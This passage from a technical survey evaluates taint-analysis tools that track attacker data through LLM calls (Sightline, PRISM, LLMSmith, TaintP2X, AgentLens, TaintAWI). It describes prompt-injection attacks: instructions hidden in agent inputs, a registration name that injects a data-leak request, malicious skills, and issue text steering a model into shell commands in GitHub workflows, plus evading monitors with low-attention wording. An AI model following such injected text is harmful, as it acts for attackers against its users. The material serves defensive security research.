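The third step is necessary because text in a prompt does not always affect the model's output. In the earlier example of label creep, the prompt contains the user's query, which determines the output, and a delimiter, which only separates parts of the prompt. The query scores +5.7 and the delimiter scores −6.7.

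Closed models don't expose their attention, so an open model can process the same prompt and output instead. Among the four models tested, this substitution changed accuracy by −4.2 to +3.2 points compared with having a model process its own calls.

#### Why a faint signal proves nothing

Information moves between positions in a transformer only through attention. The Sightline paper proves that if no chain of attention leads from a placeholder to the output, small changes to the placeholder do not affect the output. The absence of such a chain would prove that nothing flows, but in practice attention heads give every placeholder at least a little weight. An analyzer would therefore have to choose a threshold below which to ignore attention, and the paper also proves that no such threshold is safe.

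The proof uses a head that divides its attention between a placeholder and one other position. Let the number u stand for the placeholder's content. The head gives the placeholder the weight

a(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

Suppose that u = −1 in the recorded call. The attention weight on the placeholder is then about 0.000000002, so the placeholder has almost no effect on the head's output. If the content changes to u = 1, the weight rises to almost 1 and the model produces a different token. Because the weight depends on the content, a low weight for one value is little evidence that the weight will be low for another.

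Gradients have a similar problem. A gradient measures how much the output's probability changes when the placeholder changes very slightly. Say the model gives the recorded token the probability

p(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

The placeholder decides the output, since the model picks one token at u = 1 and the other at u = −1. But the gradient of log p is 20(1 − p), and at u = 1, where p is almost 1, it is only about 0.00000004. A tool that relied on this gradient would wrongly report that the placeholder doesn't matter. The factor 1 − p makes gradients unreliable whenever a model is confident, as it often is when it answers with one word such as "approve".

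These are constructed cases, and *Sightline* reports that nothing so extreme appears in its data. For Qwen3-8B, at least 11 heads gave each of the 11,746 true flows a reading of 0.01 or more. This is good evidence about ordinary calls, but it doesn't rule out text written to get little attention. The proof assistant Lean checked all the paper's proofs, so the negative results are certain even if the cases they describe are rare in practice.

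### Choosing how many flows to miss

Since no limit is safe in every case, Sightline sets its threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of true flows, such as 1%. It uses calls from many repositories with known labels. It groups each repository with its copies into a family, because calls in related code tend to fail together, and draws one true flow from each family. With n families and a chosen miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among these flows, where

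k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 1,000 families and a miss rate of 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new true flow comes from the same distribution as the others, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10/1,001, or about 1%. This method, called conformal prediction, keeps the miss rate at about 1% with any score, but a poor score prunes fewer false flows.

The main test covered 2,842 places in public code that call a model, drawn from 2,103 repository families that played no part in the training. Four open models answered the prompts. Depending on the model, 12–14% of the placeholders did not reach the output. This is about twice PRISM's 7%, though the two studies used different models and different programs. At a miss rate of 1%, Sightline pruned the following shares of these spurious flows:

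| Model | Sightline | Best other method | Sightline, threshold from another collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 43.8% |

Nemotron is a hybrid that uses attention in only 4 of its 42 layers, which may explain its lower figure.

There is little to prune, despite the large percentages. Out of 100 tainted placeholders, about 87 reach the output and 13 don't. The bridging rule treats all 100 as tainting the output. Sightline would correctly prune 6 to 9 of the 13 and wrongly prune about one of the 87, leaving 90 to 93. Even this small reduction can matter in a long chain of calls because of label creep.

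The correct answers in this test came from three language models that labeled each recorded call, much as in PRISM, so Sightline's figures measure agreement with those labels. A smaller test avoids this problem by planting a unique name, word, number or web address in a placeholder and keeping the 476 outputs that repeated it exactly. Sightline reported all 476 flows.

### Duplicated content and confident outputs

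A simple way to test whether a placeholder influences the output is to remove it and see whether the output becomes less likely. This fails if the same content appears elsewhere in the prompt, because the model can use the other copy. To measure this effect, the Sightline team built prompts that contain a value three times along with unrelated text. They then examined the 20% of ordinary placeholders for which the model was most confident in its output.

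Each score below is the probability, in percent, that a method ranks a randomly chosen true flow above a randomly chosen non-flow. Random guessing would score 50. The ranges cover the four models.

| Method | Value appears three times | Most confident outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 |
| Replace the value with another | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 |
| Remove the placeholder | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 |
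| Geometric Information Flow, based on gradients | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 |

Removal worked well when the value appeared only once, with scores of 92.9 to 96.6, but was not much better than guessing when there were two more copies. The gradient method did poorly on confident outputs, as the theory predicts.

Sightline also misses more true flows when the model's output is confident. With its threshold set to miss 5% of true flows overall on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% of those in the most confident fifth. An average miss rate can therefore understate the rate for short decisions, which are often the outputs that a program branches on. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth solves most of this problem. The miss rate in every fifth then stayed below the 1% target, and Sightline still pruned 42.5–61.0% of the spurious flows.

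### An agent under attack

Sightline's closest experiment to a security test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent reads. The experiment replayed tool calls from an agent that ran on Qwen3-8B. On 120 of the agent's turns, it compared methods for identifying which texts in the agent's context had influenced each tool call.

With a threshold meant to miss 5% of flows, Sightline removed 50.0% of the taint labels that came from texts without influence. The next best method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%. Sightline actually missed 3.9% of flows.

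None of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through under a rule like the one in FIDES, which blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label. With so few calls, the true rate of attack calls getting through could still be as high as 8%. Tainting everything would also have blocked all 34, so the benefit of removing labels must come from blocking fewer harmless calls. The share of removed labels doesn't measure that directly, because one remaining untrusted label is enough to block a call.

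This experiment uses text written by attackers, but it tests whether Sightline can recognize an influence that has already occurred. A run-time monitor needs to do that, whereas a static analyzer has to decide before anyone has attacked the program. AgentDojo's attackers wrote their text to fool the agent, but someone who knew about Sightline might look for wording that works while attracting little attention.

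### Recorded values and chosen values

Both methods determine whether a placeholder's content reached the output for the value it held at the time. Write reach(p, v) for the result when placeholder p holds the value v, and v0 for the recorded value. The experiments observe reach(p, v0). A security analysis has to know whether

there exists a value v that an attacker can write such that reach(p, v) is true.

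The answer is yes if reach(p, v0) is true and an attacker can write to p, but it is unknown if reach(p, v0) is false.

In the SQL example, the model ignores the name "Maria". An attacker could register under the name "Maria. Also list every user's email address", which puts a second request into the prompt. PRISM would have removed the path from `name` to the database because the model ignored "Maria", so the analyzer would miss the attack. The other labels in N have the same weakness. A model that refuses one request may comply with another, and the attacker's text may supply context that the model previously lacked to use a value.

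Two results suggest that this happens outside invented examples. In PRISM's test, 4 of the 30 placeholders labeled Ignored belonged to pairs that the reviewers considered open to attack. The labelers judged what the model did with the recorded value, while the reviewers had to imagine an attacker who fully controlled that value. Xu and colleagues count such cases as labeling errors and mention a system prompt that still influenced the style of the output. Some may be errors, but a label that correctly describes the recorded run can still be wrong about an attack. With only 30 pairs, the true share could be from about 4% to 31%.

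The Sightline study also tested the 906 pairs of a placeholder and an output in its most confident fifth for Qwen3-8B. It changed each placeholder in five ways, by inserting a replacement written by a language model, inserting values from three other calls, and removing the content. In 84 true flows, the replacement left the output unchanged but another value changed it. Testing only the replacement would have missed these flows, although none of the values was an attack. Sightline reported 79.8% of the 84 flows, and removal found 46.4%.

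Xu and colleagues partly answer this objection. They claim soundness only relative to their labels, meaning that PRISM misses no flow at the model call if the labels never mark a reachable placeholder as blocked. They use agreement among labelers to estimate how often the labels fail. But labelers who see the same recorded output can all agree without being able to tell what a different value would do.

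The Sightline paper limits its claim to one recorded call at a time because a model's use of a placeholder depends on the values. This limit is reasonable for a run-time monitor, which sees the attacker's actual text. In support of the paper's reconstructed values, three authors found 95 of 100 plausible, and when other models proposed new values for 100 placeholders, the result stayed the same for 96–98%. This shows that one ordinary value is a good substitute for another, but it does not extend to values chosen to cause harm.

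The 1% miss rate also holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker breaks that assumption. Neither study includes the more direct test, which would put injection attempts into the placeholders that showed no flow and count how many outputs changed. Until somebody runs it, an analyzer should rank a finding lower when a non-flow is recorded but keep it in the report.

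### Proofs for ordinary functions

For ordinary functions, an analyzer can sometimes rule out a flow for every possible value. Kishor and colleagues do this for functions written in Go by having a language model propose summaries and checking each one against the code.

The check starts from the flows that the summary leaves out. In the earlier example, a function writes a web request to a log and returns either nothing or a fixed error message. A Go function can change the objects it receives, so the request and the log are possible outputs as well as inputs. The most general summary has four flows:

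request → log
request → returned value
log → request
log → returned value

The language model proposes only the first flow, from the request to the log. For the summary to be sound, the other three must never occur. The checker rules out both flows into the returned value because that value is always a constant. To rule out the flow from the log to the request, it must examine the functions that the summarized function calls. It works out the loosest summaries of those functions that would still prevent the flow. The function that parses the request can have its most general summary, so the checker doesn't need to analyze its complicated code. The function that writes to the log must not change the request, and the checker proves that it doesn't.

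Some of the 97 summaries apply to many versions of the same function, so the test covered 2,535 functions. The checker failed to prove the summary for 118 of them, all in one large program. For another 2%, it found no forbidden flow but encountered language features that could invalidate the proof. Without the summaries, the taint analysis of three of the six programs reached a 30-minute limit. With them, checking and analysis together took at most three and a half minutes per program, and the analysis raised no new false alarms.

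These proofs assume that the program has no data races, in which parallel tasks interfere with each other's data, and that it avoids certain unsafe operations. A developer has to repeat the check whenever the program changes. The proofs also cover only explicit flows. In the example, the function returns an error when the request is empty, so the sender can determine which value comes back. The checker ignores this influence, although the same kind of influence through a model could lead an application to approve a refund.

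Within those limits, the result holds for every request, including those an attacker writes. PRISM and Sightline provide no comparable proof for a model call. The bridging rule is still the summary that covers every value an attacker might put in a prompt.

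## Tests against known vulnerabilities

An analyzer with a cautious rule for model calls should at least catch known flaws. To test this, researchers collect disclosed vulnerabilities, run the analyzer on the software version that contained each one, and count how many it reports to calculate its recall.

A test that contains only vulnerable code can't detect an analyzer that reports too much. A program that prints a warning for every function would find every flaw and score 100%. The test should also include safe code, ideally the repaired version of each application, as in the OpenClaw test of PRISM.

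### LLMSmith

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMSmith, an early tool for finding flaws like the one in Vanna. Tong Liu, the paper's first author, also found the Vanna flaw. LLMSmith searches frameworks that many applications share, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, for remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on an application's server.

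LLMSmith works backward from a sink, a function such as `exec`. It searches the framework's files for that name, builds a call graph for the matching files only, and finds the functions that call `exec`. It then searches for the callers of those functions, and repeats this until it reaches an interface that application developers use. One chain in LangChain leads from `create_csv_agent`, an interface for asking questions about a data file, to a tool that runs Python code.

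LLMSmith, Liu and colleagues' tool, extracts call chains, which show that one function can lead to another but not that any data passes between them. Liu and colleagues left out automated data-flow analysis to save time and checked each chain by hand. LLMSmith extracted 51 chains from 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, the general call-graph tool it builds on, found 13 and did not finish analyzing four of the frameworks within an hour.

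An attacker could use 44 of the 51 chains to run arbitrary code, which gives a precision of 86%. Most of the other chains existed in the code but were harmless, because the attacker couldn't control the argument or the framework isolated the code it ran. Auto-GPT, for example, ran Python code in a separate container, so its two chains were not vulnerabilities.

The search uncovered 20 vulnerabilities, 19 that allowed remote code execution and one that allowed attackers to read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of them. Attackers can trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt. The other three need only a malicious file or a direct request to the application, so those attacks don't involve the model.

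Liu and colleagues then attacked 51 applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable interfaces, and succeeded against 17. These included 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they had, but only 3 of the other 27. The 34 failures are weak evidence of good defenses, since 13 of those applications malfunctioned and 10 couldn't run code at all.

LLMSmith analyzes only Python code and detects only code execution vulnerabilities. It doesn't detect SQL injection, although one of the successful attacks on applications used it.

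### The 35 cases used to test TaintP2X

To test TaintP2X, He and colleagues collected 35 known flaws. They took 17 from the papers on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, a tool that runs applications with generated prompts, and found the other 18 by searching vulnerability databases and a bug bounty platform. TaintP2X found 27 of the 35 (77.1%), LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7. All three found the Vanna flaw that JFrog reported.

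Much of the difference comes from cases that the older tools could not analyze at all. LLMSmith had no support for the 13 flaws that weren't code injection. AgentFuzz couldn't analyze 23 cases, including every flaw in LangChain and LlamaIndex, because it doesn't support testing inside such frameworks. The results table in the TaintP2X paper marks these cases separately, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

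| Cases | TaintP2X | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 35 | 27 (77%) | 17 (49%) | 7 (20%) |
| The 22 that LLMSmith could analyze | 18 (82%) | 17 (77%) | |
| The 12 that AgentFuzz could analyze | 10 (83%) | | 7 (58%) |

On the 22 known flaws, TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith shrinks to one. TaintP2X found three that LLMSmith missed and missed two that LLMSmith found, a difference that could easily be due to chance. LLMSmith also had an advantage, because six of the flaws were first found with LLMSmith. Of the other 16, TaintP2X found 13 and LLMSmith found 11.

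TaintP2X's wider coverage is useful because LLMSmith doesn't check for SQL injection. But the 27 to 17 result doesn't show that TaintP2X is better at finding the vulnerabilities that both tools cover.

This test could hardly have shown the benefit of TaintP2X's main technical advance over LLMSmith. TaintP2X follows data as well as calls, which mostly helps it dismiss chains that carry no attacker-controlled data. The 35 cases are all vulnerable, and He and colleagues describe no repaired versions, so dismissing a chain does not improve an analyzer's score.

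TaintP2X's eight misses were spread unevenly over the types of flaw:

| Type | Cases | Found | Where the misses were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | 22 | 18 | LangChain (2), LiteLLM, AutoGPT |
| SQL injection | 7 | 4 | LangChain, LlamaIndex, Vanna |
| File reading or writing | 4 | 4 | |
| Server-side request forgery | 2 | 1 | LangChain |

TaintP2X's clearest weakness was SQL injection, where it missed three of seven flaws. He et al. single out file access and request forgery as particular strengths, but the tool missed one of the two request-forgery cases. It found all four file-access flaws, but three of them were in Devika, an agent for software development, and the fourth was in one other project.

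LangChain accounts for 14 of the 35 cases, and LlamaIndex and Vanna for 5 each, which together make up 69%. TaintP2X found 10 of the 14 in LangChain and 17 of the 21 elsewhere, so the LangChain cases didn't inflate its score. However, flaws in one framework often share code, so an analyzer that handles that code correctly can find several at once. The 35 cases are therefore weaker evidence than 35 unrelated flaws would be. The count also depends on how people divide flaws into catalogue entries. In the LLMSmith paper, three vulnerable LangChain interfaces share one CVE number.

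The set is also getting old. Of the 34 cases with a CVE number, 32 have numbers from 2023 or 2024. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tests newer software. It examines whether agents that load "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks, let the author of a malicious skill control a dangerous operation. The paper's tool, TrustProbe, had confirmed 20 such flaws in four Python agents by running them. On these agents, AgentFuzz found none of the 20, while LLMSmith found 5 and raised 328 false alarms, a precision of 1.5%.

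LLMSmith missed the other 15 because its list of sinks contained only `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`. The false alarms came from following calls without tracking data. A report counted as false if text in a skill did not control the operation, so some of these reports could still be flaws that an attacker can reach in another way. TrustProbe's score of 100% is uninformative because its own findings defined the set.

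### Agent Audit

*Agent Audit* reports the highest recall of these evaluations. Its authors built a benchmark of 22 code and configuration samples, in which experts marked 42 vulnerabilities. Some samples reproduce published CVEs, and others copy patterns from real agents or attacks on configuration files. A report counts as correct if it names the right file and line. The baselines are Semgrep and Bandit, a security checker for Python:

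| Tool | Flaws found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Audit | 40 | 6 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 0 | 23.8% | 100% |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 | 29.7% | 100% |

Bandit's figure is inconsistent with the others. The paper lists 11 flaws found and 26 missed, which adds up to 37 rather than 42. If all 42 flaws were counted, Bandit's recall would be 26.2%.

Many of the flaws do not involve taint. Twelve are exposed credentials, such as passwords left in a file. Ten are in configurations for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Semgrep found one of the credentials and none of the MCP flaws. If no flaw belongs to both groups, Semgrep found 9 of the remaining 20 and Agent Audit found 19. Agent Audit therefore found about twice as many of these as Semgrep, compared with four times as many on the full set.

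Agent Audit found all 19 flaws in the category for injection and code execution, even though its taint analysis covers only one function at a time. By contrast, the longest exploitable chain that LLMSmith extracted had a length of 12, and some chains crossed five files. Agent Audit doesn't need to follow such chains because it treats function parameters as sources, so analyzing the last function is enough. It would report that function even if no harmful input could reach it.

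The benchmark counts false alarms, and all six came from rules that flagged safe MCP configurations. But *Agent Audit* describes no repaired versions of its samples, and with almost two flaws per sample, the set is very different from ordinary code. Suppose an analyzer finds 90% of flaws and wrongly reports 10% of safe operations. In a test with 50 flaws and 50 safe operations, it makes 45 correct reports and 5 false ones, for a precision of 90%. In an application with 10 flaws and 1,000 safe operations, the same analyzer makes 9 correct reports and 100 false ones, for a precision of 8%.

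### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines static analysis with attacks on the running agent. The tool, AgentLens, builds a graph of an agent's components and marks known or suspected weaknesses and any protections. It then searches for paths from entry points for outside text to sensitive operations. For each path, a language model writes a conversation of up to five turns to try to trigger the flaw. AgentLens reports a vulnerability only if the run produces a security violation.

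The test set consists of 20 published CVEs that affect one version of OpenClaw. Lv and colleagues chose flaws with clear consequences that they could reproduce on Linux, and removed duplicates with the same cause. AgentLens found 15 of the 20, a recall of 75%, with no false alarms. Even if these 20 were a random sample of OpenClaw's flaws, the true recall could be between about 53% and 89%.

The AgentLens paper describes no test on repaired versions of OpenClaw. Its lack of false alarms is less surprising than a purely static tool's would be, because AgentLens discards any path it can't trigger. An analyzer that reported every path would do badly under this rule, so testing repaired versions matters less here than for TaintP2X. Such tests would still show whether the check for violations flags harmless behavior as an attack.

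The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, may have read about these CVEs during training. Lv and colleagues therefore asked it to find the flaws without AgentLens. In three attempts it found 0, 2 and 2 of them, so it could not simply list the flaws from memory. It might still recognize a flaw once the graph directs it to the right component, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure remains possible.

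They also compared AgentLens with the two older tools on two applications without a list of known flaws. They pooled the reports from all three tools and checked them by hand:

| Application | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow, a builder for AI applications | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider, a coding agent | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit did much worse on Langflow than on its own benchmark, where it scored 95.2%, partly because it reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing tool, but it suggests that Agent Audit's benchmark is easier than real applications. The pool contains only what the three tools reported, so the comparison doesn't measure how many flaws all three missed.

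People can also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. AgentLens derived 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities across five coding agents, and 12 of the vulnerabilities now have CVE numbers. In one of these, Aider requests an internal address of a cloud server. The address appears in a project file that an attacker could write, but in the test the user's instruction also asks Aider to fetch it, and Aider does so only after the user confirms. Aider should arguably refuse such addresses anyway, but this is weaker evidence of an attack by an outsider than a case in which the file alone causes the request.

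### What sets of disclosed flaws leave out

Recall on disclosed flaws can differ greatly from recall on all flaws, because the test set includes only flaws that somebody found and published. If researchers find flaws by searching for calls to `exec`, the set will contain many such calls, and a later tool that searches for them will score well.

There may also be few disclosed flaws to test against. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and kept only 24 as valid MCP flaws. Most were of high or critical severity, and the majority were command injection, remote code execution or unsafe file paths, which are the types a taint analyzer looks for. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which tests an analyzer for MCP servers, also measures recall on confirmed cases.

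Companies can also draw test cases from their own records. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built a set of 49 flaws at Airbnb from bug bounty reports, penetration tests and reports by engineers. They argue that public sets miss the flaws that dominate a particular company's code, such as gaps in its own access controls. A missing permission check may not involve a dangerous flow, so a taint analyzer could do well on public CVEs and still miss much of what such a company needs to find. But private records can be biased too. Authorization flaws were heavily over-represented in Airbnb's, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute to how people found them.

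Their method also suggests how to add safe code to a benchmark. To check data quality, they require each flaw to be present immediately before the company merged its fix and absent immediately after. A benchmark could run a taint analyzer on both versions and count a success only if the analyzer reports the flaw before the fix and not after, so a tool that flags everything would score zero.

The labels would need care, because a fix can make an operation safe without removing the path to it. If a developer moves `exec` into a container, as in Auto-GPT, the model's code still reaches it, and an analyzer that reports the path as dangerous is wrong even though the path exists. A fix can also fail, as when Liu and colleagues used a third-party library to bypass LlamaIndex's fix for a flaw they had found. A benchmark that labeled the fixed version as safe would have penalized an analyzer for correctly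 reporting the flaw.

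## Scans of public repositories and workflows

A scan of public code tests an analyzer on programs whose flaws nobody has listed in advance. Researchers run the tool on thousands of projects, judge its reports and send some of the findings to the maintainers. The researchers' judgments give an estimate of precision, which most of the tests on known flaws couldn't provide, and the maintainers give a second opinion based on their knowledge of the code. TaintP2X scanned Python programs, and TaintAWI scanned GitHub workflows. Six researchers worked on both tools.

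### TaintP2X on Python repositories

He and colleagues collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contain both a call to a model and a sensitive function. They kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 projects:

| What the sink does | Paths | Functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs code or commands | 74 | `exec` (31), `eval` (19), `subprocess.run` (16), four others (8) |
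| Opens a file | 15 | `open` |
| Requests a web address | 9 | `requests.api.get` |
| Attaches content to an email | 2 | `Message.attach` |
| Queries a database | 1 | `Database.query` |

Half of the paths end in `exec` or `eval`, as in Vanna. Only one reaches a database, but this is weak evidence that SQL injection is rare, because TaintP2X missed three of the seven SQL injections in its 35-case benchmark. The 75 projects make up 1.6% of the sample, but this isn't the rate for applications in general, because every repository in the sample had a model and a dangerous function, and the star threshold removed most of the small projects.

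The researchers also ran the tool with some of its parts switched off and counted the real and false paths each time:

| Version | Paths | Real | False | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain propagation from the listed interfaces | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36.2% |
| With developers' wrappers as sources | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36.1% |
| With wrappers and the language model's verdict | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64.4% |
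| Full tool, which also checks the prompt | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68.4% |

The full tool reports about as many real paths as plain propagation and about a quarter as many false ones. Most of the gain comes from the language model's judgment of each path, which removed 121 false alarms but also 10 real paths. Checking whether the prompt contains anything but fixed text removed another 11 false alarms and 7 real paths, a much worse ratio.

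In the 7 lost paths, the model may fetch an attacker's text even though the prompt is fixed, as in the earlier customer review example, or the check may have incorrectly analyzed how the program builds the prompt. He and colleagues attribute the losses to the check's strictness and don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The paper's table is inconsistent. The full tool kept 78 of the 95 real paths found before any pruning, so it lost 17, but the table lists only 4 as missed. It also lists 145 paths as correctly dismissed, although false alarms fell by only 132, from 168 to 36. The other 13 dismissals appear to be real paths. Pruning kept 95% of the real paths based on the table's count of misses, but 82% based on the original 95.

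It is also unclear what the total of 101 counts, since it matches neither the 114 paths that the full tool kept nor the 78 real ones. The paper describes the 101 as "reported" in one place and "valid" in another. If all 101 were valid, the tool would have found more real paths than its makers counted in the ablation.

The paper gives three causes for the remaining false alarms but doesn't report how common each is. Some functions only look like calls to a model. Some sinks are harmless as the program uses them, such as the `shell=False` calls mentioned earlier. Some programs validate a file path or compare a value with a permitted list at run time, and the tool did not detect the check.

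He and colleagues then sent 40 high-confidence findings to the projects' developers, who confirmed 7 and had fixed 5 by the time of publication. The researchers held back the rest, mainly because an advisory or the project's documentation already covered the problem, the impact was low, or the path was in test or demonstration code, where a real data flow may be of no use to an attacker.

### TaintAWI on GitHub workflows

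Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for workflow files that call any of the actions they had collected, excluding forks (copies of other people's repositories). They found 13,392 workflows. They set no minimum number of stars, so the sample includes many small projects. TaintAWI analyzed all the workflows in about 12 minutes.

The scan found a taint path in 881 workflows, or 6.6%. In 362 of these, a guard kept outsiders from triggering the path, which left 519 reports. Wang and colleagues read all 519 and judged that an attacker could exploit 496 of them, a precision of 95.6%. The 496 cases are in 440 repositories.

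#### What the guards did

Guards ruled out 41% of the 881 workflows with a taint path. An action's own setting was the only guard in 306 workflows, a condition written in the workflow was the only guard in 27, and 29 had both. Workflow authors had therefore added an effective condition in only 56 workflows.

Few actions offer such a setting. Only 21 of the 1,033 that Wang and colleagues studied let a developer control who may start them, but two of these, from Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the most widely used. Combining the paper's figures on use with its figures on confirmed cases shows a large difference:

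| Action | Can restrict who starts it | Workflows that use it | Confirmed cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| `claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The most useful comparison is between Anthropic's two actions, which run the same agent. Confirmed cases are about 35 times as common with the base action, which doesn't restrict callers. Developers may choose the base action for different jobs, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the difference supports Wang and colleagues' advice that actions should restrict callers by default instead of relying on each workflow's author to add a condition.

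The figures depend on TaintAWI classifying guards correctly. The researchers reviewed the 519 remaining reports but describe no similar review of the 362 workflows the tool filtered out. If an outsider can get around a guard that the tool classified as effective, that flaw is missing from every count in the study. Reporting every path without checking guards would have had a precision of 56%, assuming the tool classified all 362 workflows correctly.

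#### Sources, sinks and effects

The 496 confirmed cases break down as follows. A case can appear in more than one row of a group.

| | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Source** | | |
| Title or body of an issue | 429 | 86.5% |
| Title or body of a pull request | 50 | 10.1% |
| Comment or review | 24 | 4.8% |
| Branch name or commit data | 18 | 3.6% |
| **Sink** | | |
| Prompt of an agent | 103 | 20.8% |
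| Later script or command that uses the model's output | 419 | 84.5% |
| **Effect** | | |
| Change made through GitHub, such as a label or comment | 391 | 78.8% |
| Shell command or tool call | 307 | 61.9% |
| File written | 81 | 16.3% |
| Data sent over the network | 4 | 0.8% |

Issues are the main source, and on most public repositories anyone with an account can open one. The effects vary widely in seriousness. In the Codex labeling workflow described earlier, which is one of the confirmed cases, an attacker can do little beyond choosing the labels.

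A much more dangerous case began as an official template. GitHub published a workflow called `summary.yml` that asks a model to summarize each new issue and posts the answer with this command, slightly simplified:

```
gh issue comment $ISSUE_NUMBER --body '[the model's answer]'
```

GitHub pastes the model's answer into the script before the shell reads it. A single quotation mark in the answer therefore ends the text of the comment early, and the shell can run what follows as a command. To exploit this, an attacker would write an issue that gets the model to produce such an answer. In late February 2026, GitHub removed this execution sink by changing the template to pass the answer in an environment variable. The comment remains a content sink because the attacker can still influence what it says.

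Developers who had copied the old template didn't get the fix automatically. Their copies account for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports, or 18%. Each copy is a separate vulnerable workflow that needs its own repair. As evidence about the analyzer, though, the copies are close to a single case, because a correct verdict on one is correct for nearly all of them. They also raise the share for `ai-inference`, the action the template calls, but that share would be above 40% without them.

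#### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues switched off parts of TaintAWI and counted how many of the 496 confirmed cases it still reported:

| Version | Reports | Confirmed cases covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full tool | 519 | 496 |
| Without the bridging rule | 117 | 103 |
| Without workflow channels, such as step and job outputs | 102 | 89 |
| Without analysis of scripts | 462 | 442 |
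| Without the check for guards | 881 | 496 |

The large drop without the bridging rule shows how common it is for workflows to act on a model's answer, but it doesn't test whether the rule is correct. A prompt-to-script path passes through a model's output by definition, so an analyzer without the rule misses every such path that doesn't also have a prompt-to-agent finding. Removing the workflow channels has a similar effect because a model's answer normally leaves its step as an output. The confirmed cases all came from the full tool's reports, so no reduced version could have scored higher.

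The reviewers accepted 393 of the 402 reports that the bridging rule added (98%), compared with 88% of the 117 reports that didn't need the rule. The higher rate is surprising because the rule over-approximates. The likely reason is that reviewers who read a workflow file can check the steps before and after the model, but have to assume that the model will pass on what the attacker wants, and the same assumption is built into the rule. The 98% is therefore good evidence about the code around the model call, but little evidence about the call itself.

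#### Other scanners and missed cases

Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with four other scanners on the same 13,392 workflows. Two of the four match patterns. Prompt Injection Scanner looks for keywords that suggest the use of a model, and a rule set from the security company Aikido looks for outside text placed directly in prompts. The other two, Argus and CodeQL, track taint through workflows, and Wang and colleagues gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompts as sinks.

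| Scanner | Alerts | Confirmed cases covered, of 496 | Share of the 103 prompt-to-agent cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 64% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |

None of the other four tools found a prompt-to-script case, because none carries taint across the model call. The researchers did not add the bridging rule to Argus or CodeQL, reasoning that this would build TaintAWI's main contribution into its competitors. That is a fair reason, but it means the totals mostly measure the effect of that rule. Of the cases that all the tools could in principle report, the other four found between 64% and 76%.

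GitHub released its CodeQL check for system prompts after this comparison, but that check doesn't cover workflow files. The changes to the workflow checks in the same release concern runner labels and the wording of an alert, so they wouldn't alter this result.

The comparison also can't show what TaintAWI misses, since it counts only TaintAWI's confirmed cases. To estimate the misses, Wang and colleagues reviewed 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not reported, 100 from each scanner, and judged 13 to be real. Most of the misses came from the gaps in action summaries and script analysis described earlier.

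Thirteen in 400 is only 3%, but Prompt Injection Scanner alone raised about 2,000 alerts that match none of the confirmed cases. If the same share of those are real, TaintAWI missed about 65 flaws among them, which would put its recall below 90% before counting the other scanners' alerts or flaws that no tool reported. This is a rough estimate because the paper doesn't report how the 13 divide among the scanners.

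### From a path to an accepted flaw

*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, or *SoK* (2026), advises people who search for flaws with language models to publish how many targets and reports lie behind each result. Both scans give most of these numbers:

| Stage | TaintP2X | TaintAWI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanned | 4,772 repositories | 13,392 workflows |
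| Taint path found | 263 | 881 |
| Left after the tool's own filtering | 114 | 519 |
| Judged real in the study | 78 | 496 |
| Sent to maintainers | 40 | 85 |
| Replies | Not given | 26 |
| Confirmed or accepted by maintainers | 7 | 24 |
| Fixed | 5 | 21 |

The TaintP2X column uses the ablation's figures for the middle stages, with the problems described above.

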